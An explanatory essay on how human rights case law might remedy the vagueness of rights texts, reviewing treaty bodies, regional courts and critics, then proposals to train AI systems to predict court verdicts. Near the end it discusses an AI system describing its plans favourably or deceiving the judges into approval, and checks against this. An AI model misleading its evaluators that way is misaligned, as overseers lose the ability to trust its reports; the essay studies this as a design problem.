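# Human rights jurisprudence as a remedy for the vagueness of rights texts in AI guidance

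## Who interprets human rights treaties, and in what form

Human rights jurisprudence is the body of rulings and official interpretations in which courts, United Nations committees and appointed experts have worked out what human rights texts require in particular situations. The texts are short and general. Article 19 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (ICCPR, 1966), for example, reads in part, "Everyone shall have the right to freedom of expression".

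Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for help with a leaflet that ridicules a religious leader's teachings. The guarantee of free expression covers the user's expression, but the same article lets states restrict expression to protect the rights of others, public order or morals. The article does not specify whether a mocking leaflet could be restricted on any of these grounds, so it does not settle whether the assistant should help.

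Some researchers want to build AI guidance on human rights. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) recommends them as a set of values that people in many cultures already recognise. Critics answer that the texts are too abstract to guide a machine's behaviour. One reply is that official interpreters have spent decades deciding what the words mean. The strength of this reply depends partly on who the interpreters are and what authority they have.

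### The Universal Declaration and the treaties

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Its thirty articles cover subjects including life, liberty, privacy, expression and education. It is a declaration, not a treaty, so states did not ratify it. It also created no court or committee to decide what its articles mean.

In 1966 the Assembly adopted two binding treaties, the ICCPR and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR). Both took effect in 1976, once thirty-five states had ratified each. The ICCPR now has 175 states parties and the ICESCR 173, according to the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026). A state that joins the ICCPR undertakes to respect the rights in it, to pass any laws needed to give effect to them, and to give victims of violations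 an effective remedy. Other UN treaties cover racial discrimination, torture, and the rights of women, children and people with disabilities. Europe, the Americas and Africa also have their own general human rights treaties.

The Universal Declaration is more famous than the treaties, but the official interpreters work mainly on the treaties. A developer who bases an AI system's guidance on the Declaration therefore has to borrow interpretations of similar articles in the Covenants or the regional conventions, whose wording does not always match the Declaration's.

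### Absolute and qualified rights

An absolute right allows no restriction. Article 7 of the ICCPR prohibits torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and lists no exceptions. A qualified right has a clause that lets the state limit it under certain conditions. Freedom of expression, peaceful assembly, association and the outward practice of religion are qualified rights.

Article 19 contains an absolute right to hold an opinion and a qualified right to express it. The UN Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the treaty, confirms that the first right is absolute in *General comment No. 34* (2011), its official interpretation of the article. So a government may sometimes stop a person from publishing a view, but it may never punish the person for having it.

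An absolute right still needs interpreting, because someone has to decide, for example, which prison conditions count as "degrading". Some articles are not clearly absolute but also don't list permitted reasons for interfering with the right. Article 17, for instance, prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy, so the interpreter has to work out what makes an interference arbitrary.

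Some rights that states may not suspend in an emergency are still not absolute. Article 4 lets a state suspend some of its obligations when a public emergency threatens the life of the nation, and it lists the articles that no state may suspend. The list includes the ban on torture and freedom of religion, even though states may limit religious practice in ordinary times. Freedom of opinion is not on the list, but the UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no state may suspend it either, because no emergency could make that necessary.

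### The three-part test

When a state limits a qualified right, interpreters apply a three-part test: the limit must be set by law, serve a permitted aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. General comment No. 34 explains how this test applies to freedom of expression.

A law meets the "set by law" requirement only if it is open to the public, is precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and does not give officials unlimited discretion.

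The aim of a limit must be listed in the article that protects the right. For expression, the permitted aims are the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and public morals. Other articles have different lists. Article 18, for example, does not include national security among the grounds for limiting religious practice.

To be necessary and proportionate, a measure must be capable of achieving its aim, be the least intrusive way to do so, and protect an interest important enough to justify the restriction. The state must prove this with specifics and show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat".

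One example the Committee drew from complaints against Canada is a law that bans commercial advertising in one language to protect the community that speaks another. Even if the law is clear and public, and protecting the community counts as protecting the rights of others, the ban fails if the state could protect the language in ways that leave advertisers free to use their own. In a second Canadian case, the authorities moved a teacher to a non-teaching post after he published material hostile to a religious community. There, by contrast, the Committee accepted that the transfer was necessary to protect children of that faith in the school district.

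The test puts the issues in a fixed order and requires the state to answer each one. It does not specify how much harm justifies how much restriction, so a ruling on similar facts can help settle that question.

### The interpreters and their authority

**Treaty bodies.** A treaty body is a committee of independent experts that monitors one UN human rights treaty. The Human Rights Committee monitors the ICCPR and is separate from the Human Rights Council, whose members are governments. The states parties elect the Committee's eighteen members for four-year terms. The members sit in a personal capacity and decide by majority vote.

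The Committee reviews each state's periodic reports and replies with "concluding observations" on that country. It also publishes general comments, which interpret a right for all parties. Its decisions on complaints by individuals are called Views. A person can complain only against a state that has joined a separate agreement, the Optional Protocol, and only after trying the remedies available in that state.

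Neither general comments nor Views are legally binding. The International Law Commission (2022), the UN's expert body for developing and codifying international law, noted in its 2018 conclusions that treaties usually signal this with words such as "views" or "recommendations". In *General Comment No 33* (2008), the UN Human Rights Committee nevertheless called its Views "an authoritative determination" and told states to use whatever means they have to give effect to them. It conceded that it is not a judicial body, but said its Views have "some of the principal characteristics of a judicial decision". An earlier publication described the Committee more modestly as "neither a court nor a body with a quasi-judicial mandate". Some states have refused to accept Views against them, in whole or in part, and lawyers still argue about how much weight general comments deserve.

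No rule obliges the Committee to follow its past decisions, and general comment No. 34 replaced an older comment on the same article. In practice, though, the Committee relies heavily on its earlier work. Nearly all of the 117 footnotes in No. 34 cite the Committee's previous Views, comments and country observations.

Three regions have a court that rules on their own human rights treaty. Europe has the European Court of Human Rights, the Americas have the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, and Africa has the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. The courts' judgments bind the state in the case, which makes these regional courts the main exception to the rule that international human rights bodies can only recommend. A judgment does not formally bind other states, but their governments can use it to predict how the court would rule against them. The European Court does not treat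 its earlier judgments as strictly binding, but it requires a good reason to depart from them.

None of these courts has to follow the others or the UN committees, but they do read each other's work. The International Law Commission collected several European and Inter-American judgments that use the UN committees' pronouncements as an aid. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which also hears complaints under the African Charter, went further in 2001 and treated UN committees' decisions and general comments as standards it had to take into account. These bodies do not adopt all of each other's ideas, however. The European Court allows national authorities a "margin of appreciation", meaning some room to reach different answers, but the Human Rights Committee refuses to use that idea for freedom of expression.

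Much of the world has no regional human rights court. In *Article 19*, a 2011 commentary on General comment No. 34, Coliver expected the comment to matter most in Asia and the Middle East for this reason. For a user in Tokyo or Jakarta, the UN's non-binding interpretations are the main international ones available.

The Human Rights Council appoints **special rapporteurs**, independent experts who report on a theme, such as freedom of expression, or on a country. In *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) note that the Council has asked some of these experts to clarify legal norms, while others do so in the course of their work. Their reports are not binding, and a new rapporteur need not agree with the last one, but lawyers and companies cite the reports in litigation and in checks on business conduct.

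Most human rights disputes start and end in national courts. A national court's judgment binds the parties and often the country's lower courts, but no court abroad. National law determines whether the court must follow an international interpretation. For example, a judge may have to obey a regional human rights court's judgment in a particular case but be free to ignore a UN committee.

National courts vary in how much weight they give treaty body pronouncements, and even a single court can be inconsistent. Several have held that the pronouncements deserve "considerable weight". The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, relied on them in 2005 when it ruled out evidence obtained by torture, but gave another one "no value" in 2006, as the International Law Commission recorded. The legal scholar Machiko Kanetake, who published a study of cases from many countries in 2018, called domestic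 judges' acceptance of UN findings "highly selective". National rulings collected as guidance for an AI system are likely to reflect that selectiveness.

### No supreme court of human rights

No court has the authority to settle disagreements among all these interpreters. The ICCPR allows other international procedures alongside its own, so a regional court and a UN committee can each examine the same law under different treaties, and neither can overturn the other's conclusions.

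The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, is not a top tier above the human rights bodies, because it hears no appeals from them and individuals cannot bring cases there. It decides disputes between states and gives advisory opinions when authorised UN bodies ask for them. In its May 2026 opinion, the court repeated that it gives "great weight" to the reading of the committee that supervises a human rights treaty, but is "in no way obliged" to adopt it. It extended the same approach to the supervisory bodies of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (2026), Judge Bhandari would have given the ILO bodies only "due weight", and Judge Tomka doubted that the main one had interpreted the treaty rigorously.

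### Three questions to ask of a ruling

A developer who wants to give such rulings to an AI system needs to check, for each one, whether the answer is definite, whether the interpreters agree on it, and whether it also applies to an AI's decision.

The 2026 opinion illustrates the first two. ILO Convention No. 87 protects workers' freedom to organise but does not mention strikes. The ILO's supervisory bodies had read a right to strike into it for decades when the employers' representatives openly challenged them in 2012. The International Court of Justice held by ten votes to four that the convention does protect the right. Agreement among the human rights bodies was unusually broad. The Human Rights Committee had found a right to strike within freedom of association for more than 25 years, and the European and Inter-American Courts and the African Commission had linked the two under their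 own treaties.

Yet the Court declined to decide the "precise content, scope or conditions" of the right. As Völkerrechtsblog observed, that leaves open what happens to laws on compulsory notice, cooling-off periods or strikes in essential services. An assistant could therefore tell a nurse with some confidence that international law protects a right to strike, but it could not learn from this opinion whether the nurse may walk out tomorrow without notice. Interpreters can agree on a general proposition and still leave the practical question unanswered, so whether they agree and whether their answer is definite need separate checks, at the level of detail the user needs.

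The opening leaflet example shows why the third question is needed. Under General comment No. 34, a state may not use blasphemy laws to punish criticism of religious leaders or comment on religious doctrine. It may prohibit disrespect for a religion only where the expression amounts to incitement to hatred under Article 20 of the ICCPR, and even then the ban must pass the three-part test. This is specific enough for a legislator to act on, but it concerns what states may prohibit and punish, and an assistant that declines to draft a leaflet punishes nobody. As Thais and colleagues point out, states bear the formal obligations under these treaties, while the UN framework that asks companies to respect human rights is not binding law. The comment gives an assistant a good reason not to treat mockery of a religion as forbidden speech, but the Committee did not address whether an assistant has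 a reason to write the leaflet.

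## The charge that rights language decides nothing

A nurse who asks whether a strike without notice is lawful and a user who wants a leaflet that mocks a preacher each have a right that does not settle the question. Perhaps the interpreters have not worked out the details yet. Critics of human rights law offer less hopeful explanations, and rulings would help with some of the problems they describe more than with others.

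### Rights on both sides

The most radical critic is Martti Koskenniemi, a Finnish legal scholar and former diplomat. In *Human Rights Mainstreaming as a Strategy for Institutional Power*, he considers a proposal that officials take human rights into account in all their work, and asks how this would guide their decisions. Suppose protesters enter shops that sell genetically modified food and invoke freedom of speech, while the owners invoke their property rights. Even a deep commitment to rights would not help city officials decide whom to support.

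Koskenniemi thinks most serious disputes are like this. Nobody has an authoritative list of rights, so people can present almost any interest as a right. Any right worth claiming also puts a burden on someone else, who can claim a right to be free of it. Courts and officials balance these claims to find out where each right ends, so the rights themselves cannot supply the answer. The decision-maker also needs a view about which interest matters more, which Koskenniemi calls a policy.

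One of Koskenniemi's examples is *Chassagnou v. France* (1999). Small landowners who opposed hunting complained to the European Court of Human Rights about decrees that put their land inside the territory of local hunting associations. The Court asked whether the decrees struck a "fair balance" between the owners' rights and the general interest of the community. Koskenniemi's objection, which holds whoever won, is that people had turned to rights for protection against the general interest, but the test for applying the right included the general interest. Kumm, in *Is the Structure of Human Rights Practice Defensible?*, calls this the problem of "casual override": most rights give way to any measure that meets the proportionality requirement.

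The argument is strong against the last step of the three-part test, where the interpreter weighs harm against benefit. It is weaker against the earlier steps. A restriction fails before any balancing if it rests on a secret law or if its aim is not on the treaty's list, and the ban on torture has no balancing step.

### Vagueness that suits the signatories

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, focuses on what governments gain from vague rights. His book *The Twilight of Human Rights Law* (2014) describes the ICCPR's guarantee of free expression as "too vague to rule out significant constraints on expression", as the political scientist Beth Simmons reports in a critical review, *What's Right with Human Rights*. If a promise is too vague for anyone to show that a government has broken it, the government can ratify it purely as propaganda. Governments also benefit from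 the number of rights. Posner points out, in a passage quoted in Simpson's *Minimalism, Determinacy, and Human Rights* (2021), that a state can excuse its neglect of one right by insisting that it spent its money on others. Governments with many vague obligations can therefore act much as they like, and have little reason to want tighter wording.

Posner does not expect the UN committees to fix this, because he thinks they lack the authority to turn vague treaties into firm obligations and that their reports "overflow with sensible bromides". He has a fair point about authority, but it matters less to a developer, who needs an answer to copy and isn't trying to compel a state. The complaint about bromides matters more, but it does not fit General comment No. 34, which is quite specific about what governments may not do with blasphemy laws.

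Posner also counts the rights, finding 20 in 1975, 100 in 1980, 175 in 1990 and about 300 by the time he wrote. Simmons objects that Posner lists each requirement of a fair trial as a separate right, and counts the right not to be tortured separately from the right to complain about torture. Michael O'Flaherty, who spent eight years on the Human Rights Committee, makes a similar point in openDemocracy's *Human rights law makes a difference*. He argues that most rights in the later treaties apply the two Covenants' rights to particular groups or problems. He concedes that interpreters are occasionally eccentric.

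Simmons notices that Posner's method lets him object to a treaty however it is written. When a treaty is general, he calls it vague, and when it spells out the details, he counts more rights. Anyone who tries to answer him with case law faces the same problem, because a ruling that makes a right more specific also adds to the number of rights.

The political theorist Bellamy offers a more charitable explanation, arguing that charters of rights are abstract because abstraction secures agreement. Bajgar and Horenovsky, who propose guiding AI by human rights, cite Bellamy on this point. Simpson gives two examples. More states will accept a ban on torture if the text defines "torture" loosely. A universal right to an adequate standard of living has to leave "adequate" open, because people need different things in different places.

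Bellamy's explanation requires no bad faith, but unlike Posner's, it creates a problem for the remedy. If states agreed only because the words were vague, an interpreter who makes the words more precise gives them a meaning that some states might have refused to accept.

### A diagnostic tool and its patients' data

The philosopher Cansu Canca applies this charge to AI in *AI & Global Governance* (2019), an article for the United Nations University. She argues that human rights and ethics agree well enough in general terms, and that health, education and self-government matter in both. The hard questions start when these values conflict, and in her view the Universal Declaration gives no guidance on those conflicts.

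Canca's example is an AI system that diagnoses disease. According to a Harvard report, better diagnosis serves the rights to life, liberty, security, education and an adequate standard of living, while the system's need for patient data harms the right to privacy. If engineers can build the tool without harming privacy, everyone is satisfied, and a utilitarian or a Kantian would have recommended the same thing. If they cannot, and patients are dying in the meantime, the Declaration contains no rule for the trade-off. Canca calls this "a dead end". She sees national law as the next level down, where each country adds its own interpretation.

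She argues that ethical theories at least provide a way to continue. A utilitarian would minimise overall harm and argue about exactly where the line falls. A Kantian would ask whether privacy covers anonymised records that only sophisticated methods could trace back to a patient. A theorist of social justice would look at which groups gain and which lose.

Canca is right about the Declaration, but her account skips the treaties, committees and regional courts between it and national law. Under the three-part test, a public hospital could not justify using named records if anonymised ones would work just as well, because a less intrusive measure would be available. This rules out some versions of the tool. But if anonymised records produce a tool that misses more cancers, the test requires weighing missed cancers against lost privacy, and it doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Rights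 law therefore gives the developer more guidance than Canca allows, but it doesn't settle the trade-off that worries her. Ethics has a similar problem, since the utilitarian principle settles the trade-off only for someone who has already chosen utilitarianism.

### Vague, unpredictable or illegitimate

The critics make at least three complaints, which are easy to confuse. They say that the text is vague, that nobody can predict what an interpreter will do with it, and that the interpreter has no right to decide. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

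The legal scholar Meier (2021), in *Indeterminacy of International Law?*, distinguishes vagueness from indeterminacy. A phrase is indeterminate when it supports two or more incompatible answers to the same question. The UN Charter's phrase "armed attack" is vague, but it becomes indeterminate only when someone applies it to a borderline case, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. A vague phrase can therefore give a definite answer in many situations.

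Lawyers who know a judge's bias can forecast a decision that the law leaves open, while a forecast based on clear law may fail if the judge has a bias nobody knows about. Koskenniemi's later work relies on this difference between predictability and legal determinacy. In *The politics of international law*, he describes himself as committed as ever to indeterminacy, but his attention has moved to the "structural biases" of international institutions. A trade tribunal and a human rights court might each be quite predictable on a question that the law leaves open, because each has its own bias.

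Legitimacy concerns who should decide, and a clear answer to a rights question can make the dispute over who should decide it worse. The European Convention requires free elections by secret ballot and does not mention prisoners. In 2005 the European Court ruled that Britain's blanket ban on prisoners' voting breached the Convention, which removed any doubt the text had left about such bans. Members of the British Parliament understood the ruling but objected to it. In February 2011 they voted by 234 to 22 to keep the ban, as the legal philosopher Endicott (2012) recounts in *La vaguedad y el Estado de Derecho*.

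Case law can partly address the first two complaints. A ruling can replace a vague word with a more exact standard, and a long run of rulings lets people predict the next one even where the standard stays loose. But case law cannot show that the court was the right body to decide. Endicott does not think that deep disagreement alone makes a decision arbitrary. He worries more about courts taking on questions they are poorly equipped to answer, and more such rulings would add to that worry.

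Koskenniemi's own argument still holds in part. If a court can resolve a conflict of rights only by making a policy choice, an AI system that follows the ruling adopts the court's policy. A developer may want this, since it would otherwise have to make the choice itself. But it then has to explain why this court's policy should govern users outside the court's region.

### Easy questions

Meier began his research defending Koskenniemi's view and ended up rejecting it. In its full form, the view covers all of international law. Lawyers must show that a rule rests on what states accept, or else the rule is wishful thinking. They must also show that it binds a state that no longer accepts it, since otherwise it merely describes what powerful states want. Each kind of argument relies on the other, so a clever opponent can always attack whichever one the lawyer uses.

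Meier tests this with an imaginary Russian invasion of Kazakhstan. At the UN, the Russian ambassador argues that his country has withdrawn its consent to the Charter and so is no longer bound by its ban on using force. When the Kazakh ambassador replies that states must keep their treaties, he answers that Russia has withdrawn its consent to the treaty containing that rule too. Meier grants that the exchange could go on indefinitely. But diplomats would take it for a joke, and he thinks their reaction decides the matter. A legal question has a determinate answer when the relevant communities of lawyers, judges and officials accept one, even if a theorist could undermine the reasoning.

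Many questions in human rights law have obvious answers. If a police officer asks an AI assistant how to beat a confession out of a suspect, it is clear without consulting a court ruling that human rights law forbids the beating. Disputes with obvious answers tend not to reach court, because the side that would lose can predict the result. Published rulings therefore overrepresent hard cases, and someone who reads only the rulings will think the law is less settled than it is.

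This is a good answer to the claim that rights decide nothing, but it gives much less support to the claim that case law can guide AI, because developers need case law least for easy questions. By Meier's own account, hard cases arise when legal communities disagree, and in those cases there is no general acceptance to appeal to.

### Other law is vague too

Simmons answers Posner's complaint that treaties are vague by asking what he is comparing them with, since constitutions are vague too. Endicott goes further and argues that every legal system needs vague rules. Even tax law, which sets exact rates, has to apply them to loose categories such as "income" and "trade". A precise definition would cover some activities that shouldn't be taxed, leave out some that should, and show tax evaders where the gaps are.

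Judges can also make reasonable decisions without a common scale. No sum of money restores an injured back or replaces a child's dead parent, yet courts award damages for both. Endicott considers these awards less arbitrary than fixing one sum for every injury. On his view, a court that has to compare privacy with health is doing what courts have always done.

The comparison with national law has a limit, however. In Endicott's account, vague rules work because independent courts resolve the disputes the rules produce. Human rights law lacks the final court that a national system usually has. An assistant also has to reply to its user before any court has looked at the facts.

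Simmons has evidence that vague treaties change what governments do. Opponents of the Pinochet dictatorship in Chile rallied around the ICCPR, and women's groups in Colombia used the UN convention on discrimination against women to win more attention for reproductive health care. But these treaties worked by strengthening one side in a political struggle, which a text can do without containing an answer that an AI could look up.

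### What rulings add

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha defends abstraction more directly. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) of her paper, she considers it an advantage because a general principle can cover situations that nobody foresaw. Courts have long balanced rights against each other and against the public good, which has produced "a rich jurisprudence" for people who assess AI systems. Over time, principles often develop into rules. In her view, though, human rights can set the direction for AI governance but do not supply the mechanisms needed to put a framework into practice.

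Two of Endicott's British examples show how unevenly court rulings turn vague rights into definite rules. In the first, a government minister decided how long a murderer stayed in prison before the authorities could consider parole, until judges ruled that the right to an independent tribunal required a judge to decide. Anyone can apply that rule to the next prisoner.

By contrast, years of litigation over the right to respect for family life left judges with almost the same open question they started with. They held that Britain may not deport a foreign offender if the harm to the family is out of proportion to the public purpose. In 2007 the House of Lords described the question as whether the harm is serious enough to breach the right, given everything that weighs in favour of removal, but it did not specify what those considerations were. Endicott complains that the government had never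 explained the purpose of its immigration rules either, so judges had to weigh a harm they could not measure against an unspecified purpose.

Rulings therefore narrow the options most when the court states a rule, and much less when it balances competing interests. A series of balancing decisions may still show a pattern that a lawyer, or perhaps a language model, could use to predict later ones. But predicting how British judges would treat a deportation does not reveal the principle behind their decisions, and without that principle the decisions are hard to apply to an AI system's very different choices.

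### A shorter list

Simpson asks whether human rights would be more determinate if they aimed only at a minimally decent life, a position he calls Minimalism. He distinguishes two kinds of indeterminacy. "Practical indeterminacy" concerns who owes what to whom under an accepted right, with what priority and with which exceptions. "Scope indeterminacy" concerns which claims are human rights at all.

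To address scope, Simpson imagines two people who each list the rights needed for a minimally decent life, and two others who each list the rights needed for a somewhat better one. He expects the first two lists to overlap more, because people from different cultures disagree less about basic needs than about living well.

On practical questions, he compares two texts on education. The Irish constitution requires the state to ensure "a certain minimum education, moral, intellectual, and social". The ICESCR directs education to "the full development of the human personality". Both need interpretation, but the ICESCR calls for more goods, so officials have more to decide about how to provide them.

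Simpson acknowledges that a modest list can still be badly specified and that an ambitious one can be specified well. Ease can't be the only aim either, because the best list would then demand almost nothing. Freedom from torture appears on any minimal list, yet he notes that people still argue about what counts as torture and whether emergencies create exceptions. Rights on a short list can also conflict, since two basic needs can compete for the same money. For an AI system, a shorter list also leaves more requests uncovered, and the developer has to find guidance for those elsewhere.

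### Why more rulings can mean more conflict

Within a single court that follows its own precedents, each new ruling often leaves less to argue about. Across several courts and committees, a new ruling can also contradict one that another body has already made. The Human Rights Committee and the European Court, for example, reached opposite conclusions about France's ban on face veils. Ten rulings form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so the opportunities for conflict grow much faster than the number of rulings, although most pairs concern unrelated matters.

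A ruling can also bring more cases to the same court. When judges read the right to family life as a limit on deportation, everyone with a family who later faced deportation gained an argument against it. Endicott reports similar arguments from people facing extradition and from tenants facing eviction by local councils. Each extension settles one dispute but brings the right into conflict with a new public interest. Koskenniemi observes that every right burdens somebody, and this applies to each new interpretation as much as to the original text.

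New technology raises new questions regardless of what the courts do. Simpson's example is online communication, which made interpreters reconsider what privacy requires and ask whether free expression includes internet access. No earlier ruling could have settled those questions.

Finally, if Bellamy is right about why charters are abstract, a ruling that makes the wording exact exposes the signatories' disagreements. Developers can claim wide agreement for the general text, but it gives them little guidance. If they rely on the ruling for more, they have to defend its reading to people who never agreed to it.

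## Two proposals for guiding AI by human rights law

In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) accept that charters of rights are too abstract to guide a machine on their own. They leave the interpretation of each right to a particular adjudication system, meaning a set of courts or similar bodies. On their definition, an AI system's behaviour complies with human rights if those bodies would judge that it does.

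The judges would hear few cases. An AI system would learn to predict their decisions, using their rulings as the correct answers. To respect human rights, it would then check each of its plans and drop any it predicted the judges would reject.

*Narrow Rules are not Enough* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), a shorter version of the argument, uses the European Court of Human Rights as its model. The European Convention is about as abstract as the Universal Declaration, but in each case the Court decides whether the conduct violated the Convention. Engineers can train a classifier on thousands of descriptions of conduct, each labeled as a violation or not.

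### Three questions and a short list of rights

According to Bajgar and Horenovsky, a judge usually has to answer three questions: which rights are relevant, whether the conduct interferes with them, and whether the law permits the interference. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, an example in which a recommender system must get as many clicks as possible. The system plans to show a user conspiracy videos because people who believe them are easier to predict. GPT-3's answer identified freedom of thought as the relevant right and described the plan as manipulation.

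The ICCPR allows no limits on what a person thinks, so interference with freedom of thought cannot be justified. The case therefore depends on whether choosing videos to change someone's beliefs counts as interference. Under the proposed definition, GPT-3's answer is correct only if the chosen judges would agree with it.

Bajgar and Horenovsky apply their scheme only to negative rights, which protect people from interference. Their main examples are the rights to life, property, personal security and freedom from torture. They think the state should provide for positive rights, which entitle people to something, such as a pension. They also expect more international agreement on negative rights, since even governments that abuse their citizens are unlikely to want machines to do so on their own initiative.

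The rights limit how the system may carry out any task. They forbid a robot from keeping a house clean by getting rid of the people who live there, but they don't specify what else it should do. Similarly, an assistant probably interferes with nobody's rights whether it writes a leaflet mocking a preacher or refuses to, so the definition permits both.

### The penalty for a violation

Almost any action carries some small risk to somebody, so a system that refused all risk could do almost nothing. Bajgar and Horenovsky propose that the system estimate the chance and severity of a rights violation and subtract a penalty from the reward it expects for its task. A risk of cutting off someone's finger would carry a smaller penalty than an equal risk of killing them. Above a fixed threshold, the system would block the plan.

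They set the penalty at R/p, where R is the most the system could earn from its task. The formula works if p is the highest acceptable chance of a violation. Suppose the task is worth 100 points, doing nothing is worth zero, and the acceptable chance is one in 10,000. The penalty is then a million points. A plan with a one in 1,000 chance of a violation has an expected penalty of 1,000 points, so the system is better off doing nothing. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected penalty is 10 points, and the plan may be worthwhile.

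The paper, however, describes p as the probability with which the system should respect the right. If p were 99%, the penalty would be about 101 points, and a plan with an even chance of violating someone's rights could still have a positive expected score. An engineer would need to set p to the acceptable chance of violation instead.

The formula also assumes that the reward has a maximum, because without one a big enough success could outweigh any penalty. But capping the reward can change which risks the system takes. In the paper's example, an owner wants as many happy descendants as possible and prefers a 25% chance of 1,000 to a 50% chance of 100. If the system scores 1,000 descendants as 99 points and 100 as 90, it will choose the second gamble, against the owner's wishes.

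Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest legal penalties as one source for the severity scale. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) provides a benchmark for predicting the sums that the European Court awards for non-financial harm. But a low award doesn't prove that the violation was minor, because the Court sometimes decides that its finding of a violation is enough and awards no money.

### Which judges?

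Bajgar and Horenovsky propose that states agree on a new convention listing the protected rights. National courts would enforce it against companies, and an international agency could add a hierarchy of commissions in which lower ones ask higher ones for guidance. A developer applying the definition before this system exists would have to pick an existing body, and the choice between the European Court of Human Rights and the UN Human Rights Committee would by itself determine the outcome of some disputed cases.

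In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of ways to use law in AI design, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) list several places whose law an AI system might follow, including where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer is based and where the affected people live. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose among them.

When bodies within the adjudication system disagree, Bajgar and Horenovsky recommend that the AI system avoid anything that any of them might consider a violation. This is sensible for a cleaning robot, but it lets the strictest body set the rule for everyone. It also fails when doing nothing might also be a violation. Suppose one court holds that a newspaper archive violates a man's privacy by displaying his old conviction, and another holds that hiding the article violates readers' freedom to receive information.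 An AI system that runs the archive has to either display the article or hide it. Bajgar and Horenovsky would let it ask a human, but the human would face the same choice.

### Where no court has ruled

The definition covers hypothetical conduct, so it can apply to a plan without a ruling on it. But it assumes there is a fact about what the judges would decide, and sometimes there may not be one. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought general rules have a core of clear meaning and a vague fringe. At the fringe, judges have to make "a fresh choice between open alternatives". Two panels of the same court might choose differently, in which case a predictor can only estimate the odds. Bajgar and Horenovsky accept that some outcomes depend on who sits on the court. Their system would treat the uncertainty as a risk, and the adjudicators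 could give advisory opinions on important questions.

The supply of relevant rulings is a bigger problem. Bajgar and Horenovsky count more than 60,000 judgments from the European Court, but the defendants there are states, and an AI system's mistakes may look quite different. They therefore expect private firms to supply much of the training data and to do "most of the heavy lifting", as law firms do when they advise a client on whether a plan is legal. The AI system would then learn mostly from private guesses about what judges would say. Jurisprudence was attractive because official bodies had already done the interpreting, but this part of the plan gives much of that work to companies.

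A system that learned equally from all past rulings would preserve values that courts have since abandoned, so Bajgar and Horenovsky want legislators and adjudicators to be able to overrule obsolete sources. They suggest training the predictor to consult an explicit legal text alongside the cases, because changing the text is easier than changing what a model has learned from past decisions. This helps when a legislature amends the text, but less when a court reinterprets the same words, as the European Court does under its "living instrument" doctrine, because someone would then have to find and relabel the older cases.

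### Predicting a verdict without its reasons

A model can predict a court's decisions well using features that no judge would cite as reasons. Suppose one country loses most of its fair-trial cases. A model that learned only to look for the country's name would often predict that country's cases correctly, but it would not help evaluate an AI system's plan, which involves no defendant country.

Court documents can also make the outcome easier to predict because, as Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge, courts often state the facts in a way that already favours it. An AI system, by contrast, would have to describe its own plan before anyone had judged it, and would have an incentive to describe it favourably.

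*Whose Alignment?* (2026) tests whether models weigh facts as the European Court does. The study coded fair-trial cases by 45 yes-or-no features, such as delay and access to a lawyer, and compared the weights that ten models gave these features with the Court's. Some models matched the Court's weights much more closely than others, and those that did also tended to predict its decisions better. So in ordinary cases, accurate prediction may be a better sign of reasoning like the Court's than the example of the losing country suggests. But the Court's weights came from a simple statistical model that captured only part of its decision-making, and an AI system needs help most with cases unlike past ones.

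For those cases, Caputo cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that any two cases are alike and different in endless ways. A collection of outcomes does not establish which similarities matter. Judges' written reasons partly explain this, which is a good argument for training on the reasons as well as the verdicts. Bajgar and Horenovsky's definition does not require such training, since only the verdict determines whether the system complied.

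Under the definition, a verdict also cannot be mistaken, so an AI system's conduct complies even if the system deceived the judges into approving it. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest blocking some plans at random so that future judges can assess them without the system having influenced events. They would also let later judges, with better AI tools, increase a penalty when deception is discovered. They still regard manipulation of the judges as a serious open problem.

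### The Declaration as a source of feedback

*Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?* (Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran, 2026) describes a Google experiment that uses human rights without a court. In 2022, Prabhakaran and colleagues proposed human rights as shared values for AI. The new experiment tests whether those rights could also provide feedback for training.

The researchers had two small language models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-mini, assess 100 simulated failures of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with digital tools. The models assessed the failures under two lists of possible harms. The researchers based one list on the Universal Declaration and core principles of human rights law. The other, AIR 2024, combines safety rules from eight government policies and sixteen corporate guidelines.

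In one case, a user asks a patent assistant whether anyone has already described a new self-locking surgical suture. The agent misses a description in a Japanese manual and wrongly concludes that the user can patent the design. Under AIR 2024, the feedback is that this is advice in a heavily regulated industry, so the agent should call its findings preliminary, add legal disclaimers and recommend a patent attorney. Under the human rights list, the feedback is that a restrictive patent could affect the right to health by keeping affordable devices from patients, so the agent should suggest clinical, toxicological and legal experts and raise options such as humanitarian licensing, which would protect access in poorer places.

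Only the human rights feedback mentions patients. But neither set of recommendations includes searching Japanese sources, and the agent's actual mistake was failing to search them. If the manual already describes the suture, there should be no valid patent to license on humanitarian terms. The feedback also doesn't address a conflict in the example. An inventor could invoke Article 27 of the Declaration, which protects the material interests of people who produce scientific work.

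Two further instructions help the models rate how serious a harm is. "Vulnerability" calls for more caution when an action could harm disadvantaged people the most. "Irremediability" concerns whether anyone can undo the harm. Money can usually make up for a financial error but not for a death. Bajgar and Horenovsky need a similar ranking for their penalties, though the adjudicators would have final authority over it.

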